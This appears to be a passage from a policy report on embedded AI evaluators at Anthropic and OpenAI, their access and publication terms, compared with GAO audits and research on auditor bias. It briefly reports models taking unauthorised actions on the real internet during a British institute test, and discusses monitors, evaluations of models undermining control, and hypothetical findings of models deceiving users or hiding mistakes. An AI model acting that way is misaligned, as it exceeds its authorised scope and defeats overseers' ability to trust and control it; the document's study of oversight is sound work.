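Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it knows how customers use the models and has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with the companies that build them.

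METR followed on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its stated criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it thinks they should hold no equity in the company they examine.

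Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners.

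METR used this access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Nobody could answer that question by testing a finished model from outside. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment prompted concern in the field about how close the top companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

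### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had signed up Apollo Research and METR, along with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them. Each would examine a different part of OpenAI's safety work, with access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use.

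| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, safety practices and management of risk | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and employees |
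| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Specialists who report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Model checkpoints and monitoring records from that one run, within which METR sets the priorities |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |

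Some of this access goes far beyond ordinary pre-release testing. METR can sample the model at different points in its training and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of the monitoring. Apollo will be able to examine training data. Apollo wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of its agreement.

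In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce told readers that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more than the agreed models and documents, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can appeal against a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

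### What the critics objected to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee could not report a problem to Apollo without the company's knowledge. The CIA's inspector general, by contrast, may question any agency employee.

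Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read Slack, OpenAI's internal staff messaging system. This matters because evaluators have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it. Engineers' ordinary conversations might reveal that a monitor had been failing for weeks, which an evaluator shown only selected tests would probably not learn. OpenAI could reasonably withhold channels about personal matters or commercial plans unrelated to safety, but that doesn't justify withholding every channel, as it did.

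OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, and the point is broadly right. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, has published minimum operating conditions, but they do not settle what an embedded evaluator should see. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, because Anthropic had no standard either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's claim that access will deepen has better support. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to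 carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the programme but also point out that it fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy, so OpenAI could fulfil it while appearing to retreat from the pledge.

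### Government institutes also need permission

The British and American institutes have also relied mostly on voluntary agreements. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the British institute opened, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to let it test their models before release. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering new models before and after their release, though either company could have declined.

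The American initiatives of 2026 did not give CAISSI a right of entry, because the White House's testing framework and the Accord are both voluntary. British ministers have proposed inspection powers that would change the position in Britain if Parliament passed them.

A right to enter would not cover everything such an institute needs, because some tests require the company's active help. In July 2026 the British institute was measuring how well models could attack simulated computer networks. To make the conditions realistic, it had the models' safety filters turned off and gave them internet access. Models from OpenAI and another company took actions on the real internet that the institute had not authorised. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a private tester, reported a separate incident in which a model had attacked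 a real website by mistake.

OpenAI (2026) responded to two accidents by saying it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. This was sensible, but it may leave evaluators with less freedom than before, and a company that wanted to restrict them for worse reasons could make the same statement.

### Who is invited, when, and to see what

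Suppose an AI company runs ten monitoring systems, and its managers know that two work badly. They invite a respected evaluator to examine three of the good ones. The evaluator works carefully, finds nothing seriously wrong and publishes a truthful report, which many readers take as a sign that the company monitors its agents well. If the evaluator had picked three of the ten at random, it would have had a 53 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. The managers reduced that chance to zero without anyone having to lie or apply pressure.

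This is the simplest form of the selection effect. In practice, managers may not know where their problems are, and they sometimes send evaluators to examine real problems, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. METR's assignment to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run also looks like a demanding choice, since serious misbehaviour could plausibly appear there. A company's power to choose cases does not prove that it chose easy ones, but it does mean that readers cannot treat the cases evaluators saw as typical of those they didn't see.

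OpenAI's choice of evaluators raises few obvious concerns about competence. Mowshowitz called all four good picks, and at least METR and Apollo had already published findings uncomfortable for AI companies. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money to remain separate would suggest that Goodfire values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

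Access by agreement also affects which companies get examined. Evaluators have now worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to let them in, so the public knows most about developers that were willing to be examined. A developer that avoids outside scrutiny altogether will have no embarrassing reports written about it, and a careless reader might think it safer than one that let evaluators in.

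Timing can be as important as the choice of subject. Charnock and colleagues distinguish visits at the developer's discretion from those that follow a fixed schedule, respond to an incident or come unannounced. A company that picks the date can fix a fault beforehand, or hold the assessment when staff have little time for it. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December and so include Christmas and New Year. The dates may reflect only a wish to start quickly, but a short assessment will lose some of its working days to the holidays.

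### Refusals that nobody records

No AI company is publicly known to have ended an evaluator's access because of a harsh report. In the clearest recent withdrawal, the British institute went 17 days without new models, reportedly after a request from the White House. But companies can end access without announcing it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they never retaliate.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly fills this gap. Transluce will not be able to overrule a refusal, but its final report will state what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

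## Who decides what is published

Overseers such as GAO and AI evaluators rarely publish anything without first showing a draft to the party they examined, partly to catch mistakes and partly to keep real secrets out of the published version. An agency can dispute GAO's draft and mark parts of it secret, but some AI companies have had the right to stop publication.

### An agency's 30 days with a GAO draft

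GAO's auditors usually check their facts with an agency before they finish writing, and then send it the full draft for comment. The agency normally has between 7 and 30 days to reply. Section 718 of title 31 allows more than 30 days only if the agency shows the Comptroller General that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. GAO must not delay a report because an agency missed the deadline.

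The agency can dispute anything in the draft, but it cannot remove a finding just because it disagrees. GAO prints the agency's written comments in the report, along with its own reply. If the comments persuade GAO to change a significant finding, conclusion or recommendation, GAO must disclose and explain the change in the final report.

The committee or member of Congress who asked for the audit can request a copy of the draft while the agency has it, so an agency that talked GAO out of a serious finding would risk being noticed. The requester can also have GAO hold a finished report back from the public for up to 30 days.

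Some officials still distrust the comment stage. In August 2007, one arranged for The Washington Post to see GAO's draft report on Iraq, fearing that the final version would be softer. The draft found that the Iraqi government had met only three of 18 goals set by Congress. The Pentagon pressed for changes, and the final report still counted three goals as met but rated four others as partly met. The change was modest and may have been accurate.

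### Who decides that a passage is secret

The President and officials with delegated authority decide what is classified. GAO has no such authority, and the officials who do often work at the agency it is auditing. When a draft report uses classified or otherwise sensitive records, GAO asks the agency for a security review as well as comments, and the agency marks the passages that the public may not read.

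GAO then often produces two reports. The restricted one contains the full findings and goes to Congress and the agency. The public one leaves out the marked passages, identifies the agency that considered them sensitive, and describes in general terms what is missing. GAO also lists the titles of many restricted reports on its website, so outsiders can learn that they exist.

An agency that dislikes a report can delay the security review, because the 30-day limit in section 718 applies to comments, not to the review. It can also mark too much of the report as classified. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment. But an embarrassing fact about a weapon may also be useful to an enemy, and an official can give that as the reason for classifying it without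 mentioning the embarrassment.

GAO's study of the 1991 air war against Iraq shows how much a security review can hold back. In July 1996 GAO gave Congress a classified report and published a short summary, which concluded that the Defense Department and arms manufacturers had overstated how well some advanced weapons performed. After a request from Congress, the department reviewed the classified text again and decided that about 85 per cent of the material it had originally classified did not need to be secret.

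GAO published the fuller version in June 1997. It included an estimate that 41 to 60 per cent of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. The Pentagon had reported 80 per cent after the war.

The main conclusion was already public, so the first review mostly kept the evidence from readers for 11 months. Nothing proves that officials were protecting the weapons' reputation. Any official is safer marking too much material as sensitive, because excessive secrecy seldom ends a career the way a leak can.

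### What Congress can do with a restricted report

The fuller study came out because people outside the Pentagon knew what was in the classified one and could ask for more. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do and committees control access to the documents. A member who reads that a missile does not work can question officials in a closed hearing, press for declassification or vote to stop buying the missile.

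The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In an extreme case, Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

Nobody has to read a restricted report, and a committee chairman from the President's party may prefer to ignore it. But Congress also includes the President's opponents, who have a reason to look for what an agency wanted to hide.

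### OpenAI's approval clause

The strictest terms for AI evaluators let the company decide whether a report is published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Under one of them, a tester may publish its research only if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 among those published after such a review.

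What a tester can publish depends largely on what counts as confidential. The excerpt's definition covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If a tester finds in March that a model due out in June deceives its users, OpenAI can treat that finding as confidential until the release, and for longer if it cancels the release. In another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets last as long as the secret does.

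Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that the company had a veto. The excerpts are examples from more than one agreement, so they may not all have applied to the same tester. OpenAI did at least publish them, which most AI companies have not done with theirs.

A company can reasonably review a tester's report for accuracy, because it may know that the tester misunderstood a setting or used a faulty copy of the model. Federal agencies suggest corrections to GAO's drafts for the same reason, but GAO decides which ones to accept, and readers can see the disagreement. Under an approval clause, the company decides which corrections are made, and the disagreement can stay private.

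METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that no other report then on its website had been subject to this requirement. It had accepted less control over publication in return for access to more information. Its conclusions about GPT-5 were mostly reassuring, so the episode is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done with an alarming report.

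### Transluce's control over its report

By November 2026 OpenAI was agreeing to looser terms. Transluce has editorial control over the report on its six-week pilot at the company, but OpenAI will receive the report early and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This could cover a great deal, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it can appeal redactions the same way it can appeal refusals of access.

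The other restriction is harder to get around. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. It could not, for example, publish a finding that an internal model was more deceptive than any released one. Yet one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company was to find out what happens before a model's release.

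### Apollo's terms on redaction

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, announced the same month, limits the reasons for a redaction. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports. One will examine whether training gives models an incentive to work against their developers. The other will cover testing, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. Each report will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

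OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

Suppose Apollo concludes that a training method rewarded models for hiding their mistakes, and that its best evidence is a dozen transcripts that reveal how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that its best evidence is missing. Readers would have to take Apollo's word for it, as the public had to take GAO's word in 1996.

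The word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room to redact unfavourable findings. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will usually involve confidential information, so OpenAI could nearly always cite a legitimate reason. Obama's order has the same weakness, because it also depends on a motive that outsiders cannot see. Apollo's right to explain the redactions is probably the stronger protection. If OpenAI removed the evidence for every bad finding but kept it for the good ones, Apollo could describe how that changed its report.

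Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. A contract with confidential terms might have prevented Meinke from speaking publicly.

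### What employees say in conversation

Apollo has less freedom to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff. It may do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information in a statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo had access to the system's records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not report what the engineer had said, but it could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

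A rule like this makes sense because people misremember things and repeat gossip, and engineers may speak more freely if they know that a casual remark won't be published. According to NPR, OpenAI says it has a process for providing statements about things evaluators learn informally.

But the rule also lets the company decide whether some testimony becomes public, even when the witness is reliable and the evaluator believes them. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked, because only a few people may have known about the monitoring system, and OpenAI already has to approve the employees who may speak freely with Apollo. An engineer who understood this might decide not to tell the evaluator anything at lunch.

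GAO has to be careful with testimony too. Under the Yellow Book, its auditors should consider how reliable a witness is and look for supporting evidence. But GAO can report what officials told its auditors without first asking the agency to certify it. The agency can object in its comments, and GAO can print the objection.

### METR's statements about redactions

METR tells readers whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions. To do this, it has to read the full text, assess the evidence, and then look at what the company wants to remove. The same number of blacked-out lines could hide a codename with no bearing on safety, examples that support a published conclusion, or evidence that would make the company look worse than the public version does.

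METR's statement helps readers tell these cases apart without revealing the secret. If METR considers a redaction immaterial, readers can largely rely on the rest of the report; otherwise, they know to be wary of the public evidence. METR has also said which redactions it disputed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that all embedded evaluators keep editorial control and disclose whether redactions are material, and that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact.

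Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, because they cannot check its statement against the redacted text. A reviewer who wanted to stay on good terms with a company could call a redaction immaterial, and almost nobody could challenge that. GAO faces a similar temptation when it describes what it left out of a public report, but members of Congress can compare that version with the full one.

### What METR's staff can say outside its reports

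Official reports are the main outlet for METR's staff, because METR's confidentiality policy limits their other comments about AI companies to public information. If a chief executive claimed in an interview that no model could perform a certain task, a METR researcher who had watched an unreleased model perform it could not use that knowledge to correct the claim.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Its confidentiality policy also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside information.

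These precautions probably gain METR access that it would not otherwise get, because a company has little reason to let METR in if its secrets will leak. They also reduce the number of people who could notice an omission. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it wrote, so if they softened a finding in the draft, other colleagues would not have the transcripts to compare it with.

### Time to fix a problem before publication

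OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before the public hears about them. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that this was one of seven principles the company had published for outside assessors. The protocols OpenAI published in November include a section on "responsible disclosure periods".

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly gives its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing, since criminals could otherwise use the details. The same reasoning applies to a trick that lets an AI agent get past its monitor. It is a poor reason to delay reporting that managers ignored warnings about the monitor, because that fact would not help anyone attack it. In that case a delay mainly helps the company, which can announce the repair along with the fault.

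Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the company has not yet acted on. That would make it harder for a company to keep asking for more time.

### Who reads the unredacted version

GAO's full findings usually reach people in Congress who can understand and act on them. When an AI company redacts an evaluator's report, often only the company and the evaluator know what was removed, and the evaluator has promised not to disclose it. Under a few arrangements, others now receive the redacted material too.

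Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including whatever it may not publish about internal models. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures and even halt a model's release. But the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares when OpenAI restructured that year, so halting a release could cost the foundation money. The committee is also closer to a company's audit committee than to Congress, since its role is not to represent OpenAI's critics or competitors.

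The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to a body like the trust or OpenAI's committee. That is a narrower right than Transluce's, because the evaluator has to decide which concerns are serious enough to pass on, while full delivery leaves that decision to the readers.

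Regulators would be more independent readers. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with any available reports from external evaluators. They do so only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an NDA may prevent the AI Office from receiving the unredacted text. However, the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from the company, and Commission officials must keep trade secrets confidential. These officials are the nearest equivalent to GAO's readers in Congress, but they need to know enough to request the relevant information.

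American states offer less. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their own assessments of the risks from using models internally. The developers write these summaries and need not attach an evaluator's report. When a developer redacts a safety document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the missing text for five years, so an investigator could find it later. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its AI law.

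Congress could also subpoena a tester's unpublished findings. One of the contract excerpts OpenAI published permits disclosures required by law or by a court, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That would probably cover a congressional committee's subpoena. Senator Blumenthal did not have one in September 2026, so he had to write to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He could have requested a restricted GAO report directly.

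## How dependence changes what reviewers report: evidence from other fields

An AI company's power to end an evaluator's access could affect what the evaluator writes, but how much is an empirical question. Researchers have studied similar kinds of dependence for decades among financial auditors, pollution inspectors, credit rating agencies, factory inspectors and drug researchers. They have usually found that reviewers favour whoever they depend on, though the size of the effect varies widely.

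### A model of the decision to publish

Suppose a reviewer has found something that the examined party would rather keep quiet. Publishing it has some value to the reviewer, *V*, which includes the good it does, the credit it brings and a clear conscience. Publishing also makes the examined party more likely to end the relationship. If *Δp* is that added chance and *W* is what the relationship is worth to the reviewer, the reviewer publishes when

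*V* > *Δp* × *W*

*Δp* is only the increase in risk from a harsh report, because the relationship might end anyway. If a company would drop the reviewer 10 per cent of the time after a friendly report and 40 per cent after a harsh one, *Δp* is 0.3.

The table applies this rule to three reviewers, using invented numbers. Each has work worth 100 units in total and a finding worth 20.

| Reviewer | Worth of the relationship at risk | Added chance of losing it | Expected cost of publishing | Decision |
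|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | Withholds |
| Ten equal clients | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Publishes |
| Legal right of access | 100 | 0 | 0 | Publishes |

The reviewer with one client would still publish a finding worth 50. In this model, dependence suppresses findings of moderate importance but not the most serious ones. So a reviewer who has published one alarming report may still have withheld several lesser criticisms.

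Reviewers can also soften a finding. Suppose a milder version is worth only 12 units but raises the chance of losing the client by 5 percentage points. The reviewer with one client gains 7 units by publishing the milder version, gains nothing by staying silent, and loses 10 by publishing the full finding. Softening is this reviewer's best choice, and readers would find it harder to notice than silence.

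Having ten clients helps a reviewer only if the other nine don't react when it publishes a finding about one of them. If each of the nine also becomes 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the reviewer's expected loss from publishing rises from 3 units to 21, and it withholds the finding. A legal right also protects a reviewer only from what the law covers. David Walker could not lose his job for suing Dick Cheney, but threats to GAO's budget still influenced his decision not to appeal.

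### Bias without calculation

American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have outside auditors check their accounts, but each company hires and pays its own auditors. A company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that this pressure usually biases auditors without their noticing, a process they call moral seduction.

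People who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to accept evidence for it and look harder for faults in evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors are in the position of approving someone else's proposal, because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to accept or reject them.

Small concessions can then grow. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves accounts that plainly break the rules, hoping the client will fix them before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violations together, although the auditor never decided to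 become corrupt.

If this account is right, an auditor's sincere denial is weak evidence. In 2000 a leader of the American accountants' institute told regulators that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". The regulators were looking for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, but an auditor who does not know that they are biased will not write one. The industry pointed out that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues compare this to demanding proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer.

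In laboratory experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party skewed people's judgements. The skew persisted in their private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public.

Evidence from real audits is less clear. Findings conflict on whether large consulting fees made accounting firms more lenient, and researchers have not established that big firms resist pressure better than small ones. Moore and colleagues offer a plausible reason why big firms might not. A big firm can afford to lose a client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping it, so the partner may act as if the firm had no other clients.

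What would help depends on which explanation is correct, because a change in rewards or penalties should influence someone who weighs them but may not influence someone who already believes they are being honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing those rewards comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to undergo an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

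The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could serve a factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

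- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

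The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, and that 73 per cent were only just within it. The repeat readings showed that 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules had falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings.

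The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. That firms changed their reports when the consequences changed fits the calculating model. But inventing a reading is cruder than favouring a client on a close question, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unconscious bias.

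About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. The worst polluters accounted for the reduction. An accurate report put them at most risk because the regulator took its most severe actions in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit. Most of the improvement was in waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

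Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, or whether paying auditors from a central fund would have worked by itself. The researchers doubt that it would, because plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor or paid one on the side. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But every auditor under those rules became eligible at the same time, so something else might have caused part of the increase.

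The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of company bonds. It then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's ratings before and after the switch with Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

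Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, which eliminated the difference. That was enough to lower a company's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. Although the switch was not randomly assigned, it isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment.

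Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches by Moody's and S&P and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper attributes this to companies sharing more private information with an agency they have a contract with.

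Both studies may be right, since S&P could have learned more about its new clients and also become more lenient with them. METR accepted a similar trade when it let OpenAI approve its GPT-5 report in return for sensitive information.

Charging investors for credit ratings does not remove the problem either, since an investor who already owns a company's shares wants good news about it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that clients' holdings can bias investor-paid ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated, perhaps because the rating agency expected them to notice it.

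### Who pays for factory inspections, and who carries them out

Clothing and toy brands often send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations of the brand's code of conduct. The brand pays for some inspections and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

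Inspectors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, 5.9 on average instead of 6.5. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had inspected that factory before. Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory, which rules out the possibility that the factories that paid simply had fewer faults. But nobody returned to check what the inspectors had missed, and the brands chose who would pay rather than assigning it at random.

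These effects are real but modest. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams, so gender mix mattered about as much as who paid. Training also helped. But averages can hide serious cases. Inspectors told Human Rights Watch that they had been pressured to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on by word of mouth or in separate emails.

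An independent reviewer can still be careless. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, describes research with two co-authors on a global clothing brand that used both its own staff and outside firms to inspect suppliers. The brand's staff recorded more violations than the outside firms did. An outside firm can save money by inspecting less thoroughly, and the more separate it is from the brand, the less likely the brand is to notice. Outside firms did better in markets where the brand's staff also inspected some factories, and when a different firm had carried out the previous inspection.

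The brand was inspecting its suppliers, not itself, and wanted to know about problems that could damage its name. Its example therefore does not imply that AI companies should rely on their own safety staff. The closest equivalent in AI would be a large customer, such as a bank or a government department, that sent its own experts to test a model before buying it.

Palmarozzo also compared remote and on-site audits of companies' management systems. Remote audits found fewer violations, possibly because auditors had more trouble getting the information they needed. This supports the case for letting AI evaluators work inside companies. But the lower counts from returning inspectors suggest that familiarity leads inspectors to report fewer violations, and an evaluator who spends months among a company's engineers will get to know them well.

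### Drug trials and the studies that nobody published

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were about 27 per cent more likely to report that a product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The review found no clear difference in reported harms, though its estimate was very imprecise.

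Poor technique did not explain the gap, since company trials were about as sound as the rest by the usual measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from learning who received which treatment. But a sponsor can influence the result before a careful researcher starts work, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's. It can also decide afterwards which trials to publish.

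The economist Tamar Oostrom tried to isolate the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. In this research on antidepressants and antipsychotics, published in 2024, a drug looked 36 per cent more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Selective publication explained much of the difference, which shrank as rules began to require researchers to register trials before running them. Registration makes a missing result easier to notice.

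In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives results from companies seeking approval for a drug. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 studies positive, and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, only three appeared in journals as clearly unfavourable, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and 22 never appeared.

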